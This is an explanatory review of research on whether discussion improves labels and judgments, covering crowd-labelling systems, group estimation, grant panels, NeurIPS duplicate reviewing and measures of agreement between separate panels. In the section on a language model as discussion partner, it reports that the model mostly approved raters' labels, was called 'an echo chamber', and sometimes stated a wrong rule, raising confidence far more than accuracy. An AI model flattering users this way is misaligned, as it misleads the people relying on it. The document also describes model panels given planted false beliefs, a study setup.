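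Live discussion requires everyone to be online at the same time, and about a fifth of the 316 workers dropped out before the end. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) had avoided this problem by storing arguments and showing them to later workers. It combines three small tasks. In "Assess", a worker answers the question. In "Justify", the worker writes a reason if the system has none stored for that answer. In "Reconsider", the worker reads a stored argument for the opposite answer and may switch.

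The team tested this on 20 sentences about where people had lived, chosen because earlier workers had found them especially hard. The rules for this task are not obvious. For example, a national official counts as having lived in their country, but someone who works in a city doesn't count as having lived there. One sentence mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state", and a worker argued that anyone with a secretary of state must be a president, and so must have lived in the United States.

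In one experiment by Drapeau and colleagues, 51 workers only answered the questions, while 116 also wrote down their reasons and reconsidered their answers after seeing arguments. Accuracy was 59% in the first group and 71% in the second. The second group was already at 66% before reconsidering, so more than half of the gain may have come from having to write down a reason. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the extra work had put off less careful workers. They had used the answer key to pick arguments from the most accurate workers in an earlier run, which a real project couldn't do for items whose answers it didn't know.

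In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a mistake after reading a good one. Workers switched answers 46% of the time when the researchers wrote the arguments, compared with 20% when other workers wrote them, but the switches were no more likely to be to the correct answer. In the formula above, better writing raised both c and s.

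To reduce this problem, the team kept only workers whose own reasons scored as relatively complex on a readability formula. These workers were right 63% of the time at first and 78% after reconsidering. With this filter, the complete system reached 84% accuracy. At the same cost, majority voting on independent answers reached 58%, and an expectation–maximisation model of rater quality reached 64%. Spending more on independent answers didn't help. Most workers were wrong about many of these sentences, so adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win, as Condorcet's result predicts.

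Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) tried the same readability filter in pilot studies for *Cicero* and found that it didn't improve the quality of the work, so the 84% may be hard to reproduce. Instead, they trained workers to recognise good arguments and gave each labelling rule a short name that workers could cite. Their system then put two workers who disagreed into a live chat. Each could later chat with other partners, so someone convinced by a dissenter could go on to persuade people they used to agree with.

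Accuracy on 23 sentences about where people had lived rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 workers who chatted and by 6.8 points among 12 workers who used MicroTalk's stored arguments. In a chat, a partner can ask what someone means and address that person's own mistake, which isn't possible with stored arguments.

Each chat took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, compared with 14 seconds for reading a stored argument, and each participant earned 50 cents instead of 5. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, MicroTalk's accuracy levelled off as its budget grew, at about 5 points below that of the combined labels from the chats. They suggest that accepting noisy labels and collecting more of them may be cheaper for ordinary training data.

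Cicero's most impressive result came from word puzzles based on the game Codenames, in which workers had to find the one word related to a positive clue and to none of the negative clues. In a practice puzzle, the candidates were "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues were "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues were "corporation" and "speed". "Business" fails because it is related to "corporation", and "knot" fails because a knot is a unit of speed. "Card" is right because cards come in suits. Discussion raised the accuracy of 12 workers from 66.7% to 98.8%. The experiment had no comparison group, and the researchers designed the puzzles so that every wrong word had a decisive objection. The result shows how well discussion can work when anyone can see that an objection is correct.

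These labelling experiments provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they draw most of their sentences from the same dataset, MicroTalk. Schaekermann and colleagues took their 40 sentences from it, and Chen and colleagues reused its 20 test sentences and added three. The evidence for discussing labels on this task therefore comes largely from a few dozen sentences, many of which the researchers chose because they were difficult.

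### Five people, one minute

A much larger experiment used ordinary factual questions. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first had 20 seconds to answer each question alone. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, they answered all eight again alone. The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data.

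The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 first answers. But a single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers.

These two results fit together once we separate shared errors from individual ones. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but leaves any error that most people make. The typical error of an average of n independent answers is

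√(b² + v²/n),

where b is the shared error and v is the spread of the answers around it. As a made-up example, people's first answers might be 10 units too high on average, with a spread of 30. Group answers might be 4 units too high, with a spread of 16.

| Average of | Shared error | Random error left | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 first answers | 10 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| 1 group answer | 4 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
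| 1,400 first answers | 10 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| 4 group answers | 4 | 8.0 | 8.9 |

A single group gains almost no accuracy because its answer is less biased but more erratic. Averaging the answers of a few groups removes this variation, whereas a crowd of any size would still be 10 units off.

In the Buenos Aires data, consensus answers were less biased than the average of the members' first answers. Answers within each group moved closer together, but the groups moved further apart from each other. People running a project with only one group would see agreement rise and might not realise that another group could have settled on a different answer.

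Navajas and colleagues also checked whether people improved simply by answering twice. On the four questions that nobody discussed, second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. This control is incomplete because the questions were different, and people had a second 20 seconds to answer them but no extra minute to think. Some of the gain on the discussed questions could have come from that minute.

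Groups didn't seem to be applying a simple formula. Their answers were more accurate than those from seven simulated rules, which included taking the median and following the most confident member. Another of the rules gave more weight to people who barely changed their minds, an idea related to that in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. In a follow-up experiment, 100 students did the same task in a laboratory and rated how they had reached agreement. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" averaged 7.7 out of 10, well above the score for "we averaged our estimates". These ratings are consistent with the simulations, though people may not know exactly how their group decided.

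### Seeing other people's answers without their reasons

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports a less welcome effect of social influence. In sessions of 12, 144 students in Zurich sat in separate cubicles and estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every estimate that was close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the average of the group's estimates, all 12 estimates, or no estimates, and they never saw anyone's reasons.

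When students could see other people's estimates, their own converged and they grew more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues point out that this convergence could mislead anyone who relies on the group, because a narrow range of estimates looks like evidence that the truth lies inside it.

The experiment is often cited as showing that influence makes crowds worse, but the effect on individuals can be the opposite. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem. If we measure errors by their squares, then

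collective error = average individual error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's mean. If diversity falls and the collective error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too.

If two people guess 80 and 140 when the truth is 100, their squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000. Their mean is 110, so the collective error is 100 and diversity is 900. If each then sees the other's guess and moves towards the middle, to 105 and 115, their squared errors average only 125, but their mean is still 110 and the collective error is still 100. Both people are now closer to the truth, but the range of their guesses no longer contains it.

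*Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports this kind of individual gain. In a game where groups of six guessed proportions, the median participant's error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange of answers and to 9.8 after the second. A labelling project could easily misread such a result, because its raters would agree more and each would be more accurate on average, but the final labels would be no better than an average of the first-pass scores.

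Showing people more detail about others' answers doesn't seem to make up for leaving out the reasons. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) compared groups that saw everyone's estimates with groups that saw only an average, and found similar improvements in accuracy.

An average can also be far from the right answer. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but the first guesses in the Zurich experiment averaged 2,644 because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which very high guesses affect less, was 132.

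The same issue affects the Delphi method, a 1950s procedure for collecting expert judgments. As Schaekermann and colleagues describe it, experts answer a questionnaire and justify their answers. A facilitator summarises the estimates, filters out irrelevant comments and sends the results back for another round. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until everyone agrees. The experts stay anonymous and never interact directly, which should make them less likely to defer to a famous colleague.

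However, anonymity doesn't stop people from moving toward the group's answer. The students in Zurich worked in isolation and had no financial reason to conform, but their answers still converged. A Delphi round in which experts see only the group's average would closely resemble that experiment, and their eventual consensus would be weak evidence that they were right. A round in which they also see each other's reasons is closer to MicroTalk. Convergence in a Delphi study is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the facilitator sent back. It is even harder to interpret if the study stops when everyone agrees, because the procedure then ends as soon as people have conformed, whether or not anyone has found a better reason.

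Whether seeing others' answers helps also depends on where people start. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a mathematical model to argue that the question of whether influence is good or bad overall is ill-defined, because the result depends on how diverse and how accurate the first answers are. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, using four earlier experiments with 2,885 people. The effect depended jointly on the distribution of first estimates and how concentrated influence was in a few people. For example, if most people start too low, moving towards a few influential people helps when those few start near the truth but hurts when they are the furthest off.

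### A language model as the discussion partner

If much of the benefit comes from having to defend an answer, a rater may not need another person to talk to. Khadar and colleagues tested this by instructing a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, to behave like Socrates, asking raters for evidence and pointing out gaps in their reasoning without supplying an answer. Each of 133 people labelled one Amazon review for sarcasm and one sentence about where a person had lived or died, discussed both with the model, and could then change their labels.

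On the 21 sentences with known answers, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%. The researchers compared this with data published by Schaekermann and colleagues, in which accuracy had barely risen, rather than running a new group of people who talked to each other. This comparison can't show that the model is a better discussion partner than a person. The two studies recruited people on different sites seven years apart, and the live groups discussed only disputed texts, whereas everyone in the new study talked to the model. The new study also had no group that reconsidered alone.

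The gain is also less impressive than it looks. Of 71 labels, 38 were right before the conversation and 46 after. According to the published breakdown, the correct answer was "not expressed" for 45 of the 71, so someone who always gave that answer would have got 45 right (63.4%). Most of the changes were towards "not expressed". Khadar and colleagues report that the model sometimes wrongly told people that a sentence had to state the relation explicitly, when an implied one could count. This error pushes people towards "not expressed", which was usually correct here, so some of the improvement may have come from the error. Repeating the test on sentences where "expressed" is correct more often would show how much.

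Confidence rose far more than accuracy. Across both tasks, people were "very sure" of 57.5% of their labels before the conversation and 85.3% after it. The model's most common kind of message approved the person's label, and one participant called it "an echo chamber". Another reasoned that if the chatbot understood a distinction, other people would too. A project that gave more weight to confident raters would be favoring people whose labels the model had approved.

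The model did make people explain themselves, and they wrote longer messages than the workers in the live groups. This fits MicroTalk's finding that accuracy was higher when people had to write a reason. But a partner with no information beyond what the rater has said can't supply a missing fact. The first rater of the cold-remedy reply might give a model several sensible reasons for "fine" and become more certain of it, without learning about the decongestant.

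### Reasons that other people can check

Discussion works best when someone in the group has a reason that the others can recognise as correct. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10 cents. One person who points out that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20 can correct everyone else, however many there are. Nesta's *To make better decisions find people to argue with* describes how most people fail a tricky reasoning problem alone but soon agree on the right answer when they can talk.

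The Codenames puzzles and some of the sentences about where people had lived work in the same way, because a worker can cite a rule. By contrast, a student who happened to know the number of murders in Switzerland could not have proved it to the others, and the experiment didn't allow them to try. The height of the Eiffel Tower is an intermediate case. Nobody can derive it, but someone might reason from the height of a building they know, and the others can judge whether the comparison is sensible.

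In Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment, disputes were harder to resolve when workers attributed them to a vague definition, conflicting evidence or personal taste. When workers thought a text needed expertise they lacked, the groups that did agree were more often wrong. Because nobody could check the arguments, agreement had to come from something else, such as confidence or persistence.

Discussion is also less likely to help when people have nothing new to tell each other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about science and technology after reading a debate in which two copies of an AI model argued for opposite answers. In one arm, reading the debate raised individual accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another, people read a debate and then talked in groups of two to four for three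 to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the conversation. Everyone had already read the best arguments for both sides, so they may have had little left to teach each other.

Carro and colleagues found that voting gave the largest gains. When they combined people's answers after the debate, weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. They calculated this from data already collected in two of the study's arms, so it isn't a direct test of voting against discussion. Even so, the extra conversation took time and showed no sign of improving the labels.

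Pressure to agree can lower accuracy when the arguments are evenly matched. The same team tested panels of three copies of an older language model, Claude Sonnet 4, after instructing some copies to hold false beliefs. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Models in the minority gave way 54% of the time and models in the majority 5%. Without the requirement, those rates were 25% and 8%, and accuracy barely changed. Mixed panels of seven models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, which suggests that the identical copies were too similar to help each other. Human raters may behave differently from models with planted beliefs, but the result is a reason to let raters record a final label privately, as Schaekermann and colleagues did.

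It also matters that people commit to their own answers before they meet, because the group then starts with whatever each of them noticed. If they hear the first speaker before making up their minds, some of that is lost, and nobody can tell afterwards how many people had reached the same view alone. Nearly all of these experiments collected private first answers, so they can't show how much worse discussion would have been without them.

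To measure how people's influence on each other affects the average of their answers, Navajas and colleagues compared averages of people from the same groups with averages of equally many people who had each been in a different group. The averages of people from different groups had 26% less error. The average of five people from five separate discussions was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. For a project with fifteen raters, this favours five separate groups of three, with one vote per group, over one large meeting.

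How far this applies to deliberated labels depends on what the raters disagree about. A rater who finds the decongestant on the leaflet can show it to a colleague, and the discussion should go much as it does with the bat-and-ball problem. But two raters who both know about the decongestant may still disagree about whether a small risk makes the reply "harmful", and neither can prove the other wrong. Grant panels and medical adjudication involve both kinds of dispute, often in the same case.

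## Replicated panels: whether separate groups reach the same conclusion

Grant applications have no known correct score, so researchers can't check whether a panel's discussion led to the right one, but they can check whether another panel would have given the same score. If two groups of equally qualified reviewers discuss an application separately, and one rates it outstanding while the other rates it good, the score depended on who was on the panel.

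### What a second panel can reveal

If three raters discuss the chatbot's reply about the cold remedy and all mark it "harmful", they have reached one conclusion together, and their agreement doesn't show whether other people would have reached it. To find out, the company has to give the same replies to another three raters who never speak to the first three. It should also assign raters to panels at random. Otherwise, the panels might disagree simply because one has more pharmacists.

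Agreement between panels doesn't prove that their labels are accurate, since both may make the same mistake. Disagreement is more informative, because when two panels give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, even if each was unanimous. If the question has no right answer, disagreement shows that the label depends partly on which panel gave it.

Panels would agree to some extent even if their members never talked, so researchers compare the panels' average scores before and after discussion. When careful reflection would lead most people to the same conclusion, a discussion that helps them reflect should bring separate panels closer together.

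### Four panels and 25 grant applications

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and divided them into four panels of 8 to 12 people. Three panels met in person and one met by video. The panels drew on a shared pool of 25 real grant applications for cancer research, with the applicants' names changed.

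The panels followed NIH procedure. Three assigned reviewers read each application and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed only the half of the applications with the best average scores, for about 15 minutes each. Afterwards, the three reviewers announced their final scores and everyone else scored privately. The final panel score was the average of all these scores, multiplied by ten.

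| Scores | Average alpha within panels | Alpha between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panels, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion raised agreement within each panel from almost none to a moderate level, but agreement between panels fell to chance level. An organiser who ran only one panel would have seen only the within-panel results in the first column and concluded that the meeting had worked.

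NIH's scoring rules partly explain the high figure for whole panels. Most members weren't assigned the application, and NIH expects them to score within the range that the three assigned reviewers announce, or to tell the panel if they don't.

One application, under the pseudonym "Abel", had preliminary averages of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 in the three panels that discussed it. Its final panel scores were 20.0, 29.1 and 50.0, so the gap between the panels grew from 1.3 points to 3 on the preliminary scale. Scores barely changed in the first two panels, while the third panel's reviewers went from 3.3 to 5.0. Abel finished as the best application in the first panel and the worst of those discussed in the third. The fourth panel didn't discuss it because its preliminary average there, 3.7, wasn't good enough.

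At least two panels discussed 12 of the applications. The average gap between the highest and lowest panel, measured by the assigned reviewers' scores, grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points. The gap widened for seven applications, narrowed for three and stayed the same for two.

The Spearman–Brown formula suggests why. Before discussion, alpha across individual reviewers was 0.084. For averages of three independent reviewers, the formula predicts 3 × 0.084 / (1 + 2 × 0.084) = 0.22, almost exactly the 0.23 found between panels. After discussion, agreement between panels fell to 0.10, about what single reviewers would give. It is as if each panel had adopted one member's opinion, so averaging its three scores no longer cancelled out personal reactions. The growth in the gaps by a factor of 1.8 also fits this explanation, since a single score varies √3, or 1.7, times as much as an average of three independent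 ones.

Discussion did not necessarily make the scores worse. In the Buenos Aires experiment, which had an answer key, the groups' answers also moved apart, yet the average of several groups was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. The reviewers in one of Pier and colleagues' panels may also have learned from each other. But an applicant gets only one panel, and discussion did not make that panel's score more reproducible.

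### Deciding what a four means

Pier and colleagues filmed the meetings and found 71 moments when reviewers discussed how to use the scale, lasting about half an hour in total. Reviewers explained their own scores in 56 of them and challenged someone else's score in the other 15, as in the remark that gave the study its title.

In the first panel, three reviewers each announced a final score of 4 for an application called "Molloy". The chair replied that the concerns they had raised were serious and that "four is a very high score". All three then changed their scores to 5. Molloy had started with an average of 3.0 in both this panel and another, but it finished with 50.0 in this panel and 30.0 in the other.

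The chair's remark was about what a 4 means and contained no new information about the application. NIH defines its scores only with adjectives such as "excellent", so each panel had to decide what a 4 means, and each did so separately. This resembles two companies writing different guidelines for the word "harmful", except that nobody writes the panels' rules down, so nobody outside the room can find them or object to them.

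Panels with more challenges also changed more scores. The correlation was 0.98, but having only four panels makes that figure much less informative, and the study can't show that the challenges caused the changes. Differences in harshness can't fully explain why the panels disagreed. Two panels that differed only in harshness would rank the applications in the same order, but the Abel application came top in one panel and bottom in another.

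Pier and colleagues suggest moving reviewers between panels so that standards spread, or having every panel score a few common benchmark applications. In a later talk, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), Carnes and Pier proposed training chairs to notice when a panel is inventing its own norms. Any of these might make panels agree more. But panels that exchange members are no longer independent, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that the conclusion is reproducible.

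The study's main weakness is its size. The comparison of gaps rests on 12 applications, and the increase just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The applications were also similar in quality, because NIH had funded 16 of the 25 at the first attempt and the other nine after revision. A narrow range of quality lowers reliability, as it did at the Foundation Dam. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a demonstration in which reliability often falls to zero when reviewers' scores cover only proposals of similar quality, even if it is adequate for the full set.

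Part of the fall in alpha between panels could come from a difference in which applications were counted. The preliminary figure includes applications that panels never discussed, whereas the final figures cover only those in the top half of a panel's list. The growing gaps are better evidence because they follow the same 12 applications from start to finish.

### Replications with more items

An earlier Finnish trial found that discussion made no difference to how well panels agreed. In *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals* (2012), Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that reviewed the same 65 proposals. The kappa between the panels' scores was 0.23 after discussion, and it was also 0.23 when the researchers instead averaged each panel's independent scores.

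With 65 proposals, neither figure is precise, so a modest benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. Still, the averages were available before anyone met, and a funder that wanted only a reproducible score would have gained nothing from the meeting.

The largest replication comes from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that rejects about three-quarters of the papers it receives. In 2014, the conference sent about 170 papers to two separate committees (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). It repeated the test in 2021 with 882 papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The reviewers didn't know that a second committee was reading the same paper.

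In 2021, the committees reached opposite decisions on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have split on 35.1%, so kappa was about 0.35. These figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, kappa was about 0.31. One committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

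The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A project that labels its very best or very worst items can expect similarly low agreement.

Reviewers at NeurIPS first write their reviews alone, then read the authors' reply and discuss the paper. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before this stage and 0.586 after it, so the replies and discussion did not bring the committees noticeably closer. Some authors replied only to the committee that seemed more favourable, which may have kept the scores from converging.

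On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. Anyone who saw only one committee would have taken its unanimity as a sign that the paper was easy to judge.

After NeurIPS announced its decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed each committee's chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what they now thought. They got responses about 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline, with no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right.

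Some splits had a definite cause, such as an error in a proof that only one committee noticed. A combined panel could probably have settled those, as two raters could settle the decongestant question. A combined panel would also have reached a decision on borderline papers and those that split the committees over taste, but there is less reason to think that a third panel would have reached the same one.

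None of the three studies found that separate panels agreed appreciably more after discussion. The Finnish and NeurIPS results suggest that discussion leaves agreement between panels about the same. It seemed to reduce agreement in Pier and colleagues' study, but whether it can do so remains uncertain.

### What funders' records and reviewers' opinions can show

Funders have records of far more panels than any experiment has included, but they nearly always send each application to only one panel. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) examined 1,395 applications from 61 NIH panels. The assigned reviewers' average score before the meeting correlated at 0.78 with the panel's final score. For about 13% of applications, the score changed enough to matter for funding, but the records can't show whether discussion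 in a second panel would have changed the same scores in the same direction.

European records show even smaller changes. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studied 24,897 proposals for research training and fellowships. Three reviewers scored each proposal separately and then met to agree on a score. The agreed score correlated at 0.957 with the average of the separate scores, and the two differed by less than two points out of 100 for 61% of proposals.

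That correlation isn't evidence of reproducibility, since the same three people produced both numbers, but it suggests the funder could have predicted most agreed scores without a meeting. The reliability of the reviewers' separate scores is more relevant. It was 0.67, far above the 0.08 among Pier and colleagues' reviewers. A wider range of quality probably explains part of the difference, because the European data include weak proposals as well as strong ones.

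The Swiss National Science Foundation compared its panel meetings with a simulated procedure that used only reviewers' written scores. According to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (2021), the two methods led to the same funding decision for 80.6% of 134 applications. Some of the reviewers whose scores went into the simulation also sat on the panel, so two fully separate panels might well have agreed less often.

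Reviewers think well of panel discussion. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 671 scientists who had recently served on a panel. Of these, 88% considered the discussions fair and balanced, and 60% thought they had promoted the best science. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited responded, so either satisfied or dissatisfied reviewers could be over-represented.

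The survey is good evidence about things members can observe, such as whether everyone got a chance to speak. Members can't tell whether the panel picked the best applications, because each of them saw only one panel reach one set of conclusions. The scientists in Pier and colleagues' panels would have watched their scores converge, but they couldn't have told from this whether the group was finding the truth or settling on conventions of its own. Some of the survey's written comments were more critical, and one respondent complained that scores sometimes follow the assertiveness of a reviewer's opinions more than their logic.

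Researchers are more sceptical when they are asked to imagine a second panel. In a survey reported in *Can’t We Do Better?*, they imagined a panel that funds 20 of 100 proposals and estimated how many of those 20 another panel would choose. More than half expected the second panel to disagree about at least half of them, which is close to what happened at NeurIPS.

### Cross-replication reliability

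Kappa can compare two panels if each gives one conclusion per item. Many labelling projects instead have several labels per item from each of two groups, such as crowd workers in two countries. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extended kappa to this case. Their coefficient, which they call cross-kappa, is

cross-kappa = 1 − d_o / d_e.

To calculate d_o, we pair every label from the first group with every label from the second group on the same item, and find the share of pairs that differ. We calculate d_e the same way, except that we pair the two groups' labels whether or not they are for the same item. For scores on a scale, we use the average squared difference instead of the share that differ.

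For example, two panels of three raters each label ten chatbot replies. Everyone in the first panel marks replies 1 to 5 "harmful", and everyone in the second marks replies 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 "harmful". Kappa within each panel is 1. The panels differ on replies 4, 5, 6 and 7, so d_o is 0.4. Each panel marks half the replies "harmful", so d_e is 0.5. Cross-kappa is 1 − 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.2.

A low cross-kappa can also have a duller explanation. If raters within each group label almost at random, they can't agree with the other group either. To allow for this, Wong and colleagues divide by the agreement within the groups:

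normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(agreement within group 1 × agreement within group 2).

A value near 1 means that raters differ from the other group about as much as they differ from their own.

The team tried this on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the same videos using the same form.

| Emotion | Cities | Agreement within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
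|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters in Mexico City agree with raters in Budapest about sadness nearly as well as they agree with each other. Awe has a low cross-kappa mainly because raters in the same city hardly agree about it. Contentment is more worrying because knowing how people in Mexico City label a face doesn't help predict how people in Kuala Lumpur will label it, even though agreement within each city is respectable. A project working in only one of these cities would have had no reason to doubt its labels.

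These groups came from different populations, so the result doesn't mean that either city's labels are arbitrary. People in the two cities may read faces differently or use the word "contentment" differently. Panels formed at random within one population test whether the conclusion depends on who happens to be on the panel. A project needs such panels to know whether to trust its discussions, and it needs to compare populations if it wants its labels to hold for users everywhere.

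Normalised cross-kappa is unsuitable for labels given after discussion. Discussion raises agreement within panels, which enlarges the denominator and makes the panels look less alike than they are. It is safer to calculate plain cross-kappa for both the first-pass and final labels and see whether it rises. Wong and colleagues leave open how to calculate confidence intervals for their measures and how the measures behave when one label is very rare.

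### Adding a second panel to a labelling project

Few projects publish a check of whether separate panels agree. In medicine and psychiatry, researchers often have a panel of experts agree on a diagnosis and treat it as the reference for judging a test or training an AI model. Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *The LEADING guideline*, ask such studies to report reliability between raters and between panels. Most of the 30 recent studies they examined had not reported it.

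A project can duplicate only a sample of its items. NeurIPS sent a random 10% of its papers to a second committee, which added about 10% to the reviewing workload. For a project with 1,000 items, the same share is 100 duplicates. If "fine" and "harmful" are equally common and the panels agree on 80 of the 100, kappa is 0.60, plus or minus about 0.16. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish good reproducibility from poor, but it could easily miss a small effect of discussion.

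In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) brought the same online juries back together under new pseudonyms, so that members didn't realise they had worked together before. The juries judged similar cases as consistently as individuals did, and more consistently than when the researchers combined members' views without deliberation. But part of this consistency arose because discussion strengthened the majority's initial view, so a jury with a different initial majority could be just as consistent and reach the opposite verdict every time.

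## Comparisons of tie-breaking rules: majority, third rater, expert or discussion

Most projects that collect two labels per item keep only one, so they need a rule for items on which the raters disagree. The choice of rule can change which students pass an exam and which patients a study counts as ill. It can also make the raters look far more reliable than they were.

### One essay scored 2 and 4

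Suppose two raters score an essay from 1 to 6, and one gives it a 2 and the other a 4. The exam board could record the average, or it could ask a third person to score the essay. It could then average all three scores, take the majority or the median, or average the two closest scores and drop the other. If the third person is a senior expert, the board might use only that person's score.

| Rule | Third score is 3 | Third score is 4 | Third score is 5 |
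|---|---|---|---|
| Average the first two | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average all three | 3 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Majority | None | 4 | None |
| Median | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Average the closest pair | 2.5 or 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Expert's score replaces both | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With a pass mark of 3.5, an essay whose third score is 4 fails under the first two rules and passes under the other four. If the raters discuss the essay instead, they could give it a 2, a 3 or a 4, depending on who persuades whom.

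Medical researchers use several of these rules. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, two ophthalmologists graded each photograph of the back of the eye, a third graded those on which they differed, and the researchers took the median grade. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and one of two senior consultants decided whenever the three were not unanimous, so a consultant could overrule two ophthalmologists who agreed.

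The closest-pair rule protects against blunders, such as a rater entering the score for the wrong essay, but it handles ordinary noise poorly. If three raters' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the typical error is 0.58 times a single rater's for the average of all three scores, 0.71 times for the average of the first two, and 0.80 times for the average of the closest pair. Two scores are often close by chance, and the score the board discards would have helped cancel their error. The closest pair's disadvantage is even larger when the first two scores are far apart, which is when boards ask for a third.

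### How a third rater inflates reliability

The closest-pair rule also removes the evidence that raters disagreed. *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability* (Szafran, 2017) describes a university where pairs of teachers scored 113 student assignments from 0 to 4 on five qualities. When two scores differed by more than a point, a third teacher scored that quality, and the university usually dropped the outlying score. For each quality, only 11% to 16% of assignments needed a third score.

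The university calculated reliability after this step and reported an average of 0.67 across the five qualities, compared with 0.31 for the two original raters. For how well students addressed their audience and purpose, it reported 0.69, compared with 0.09 originally.

Szafran then repeated the procedure ten times with random numbers instead of scores. The average reliability was 0.64, almost as high as the university had reported. The rule replaces large disagreements with small ones, so the remaining scores must look consistent whether or not anyone read the essays. Szafran quotes an earlier critique that calls the resulting coefficient "a kind of fraud".

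High reliability after disagreements are resolved is a poor reason to prefer a tie-breaking rule. Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four rules that were common among American testing agencies. Some rules produced higher reliability than others, but some of the higher figures could be artificially inflated. The choice of rule could also change the percentage of papers that passed. Elosua Oliden (2022), in *Validity evidences for scoring procedures of a writing assessment task*, compared averaging two scores, averaging all three, and a third-rater rule. The third-rater rule produced the highest reliability but did worse on a test of whether the scores measured a single underlying quality.

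### Checking the rules with a second team

A fairer test is to apply the same rule to the scores of two separate teams and compare the results. Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, did this for Pennsylvania's writing test. More than 1,500 students wrote four essays each, and two separate teams of three scored every essay. Hill could therefore calculate the scores each rule would have produced without having any essay rescored.

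Bringing in the third scorer after any disagreement would have meant rescoring 79% of the essays. The correlation between the two teams' total scores was 0.85 with or without the third scorer. The share of essays that one team passed and the other failed fell only from 14.0% to 13.3%. The third scorer did seem to help on another measure, as the share of essays on which the teams' totals were within two points of each other rose from 56% to 68%. But the rule also made nearly all the totals even, and when Hill just rounded the original totals up to even numbers, the share rose to 64%.

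Hill then tried rules aimed at the pass mark.

| Rule for passing an essay | Essays rescored | Failed by both teams | Passed by one team only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scorers must pass it | None | 33% | 18% |
| Either scorer may pass it | None | 18% | 14% |
| Third scorer decides when two split | 18% | 26% | 13% |
| Third scorer reads near misses, and the best two scores count | 19% | 18% | 12% |

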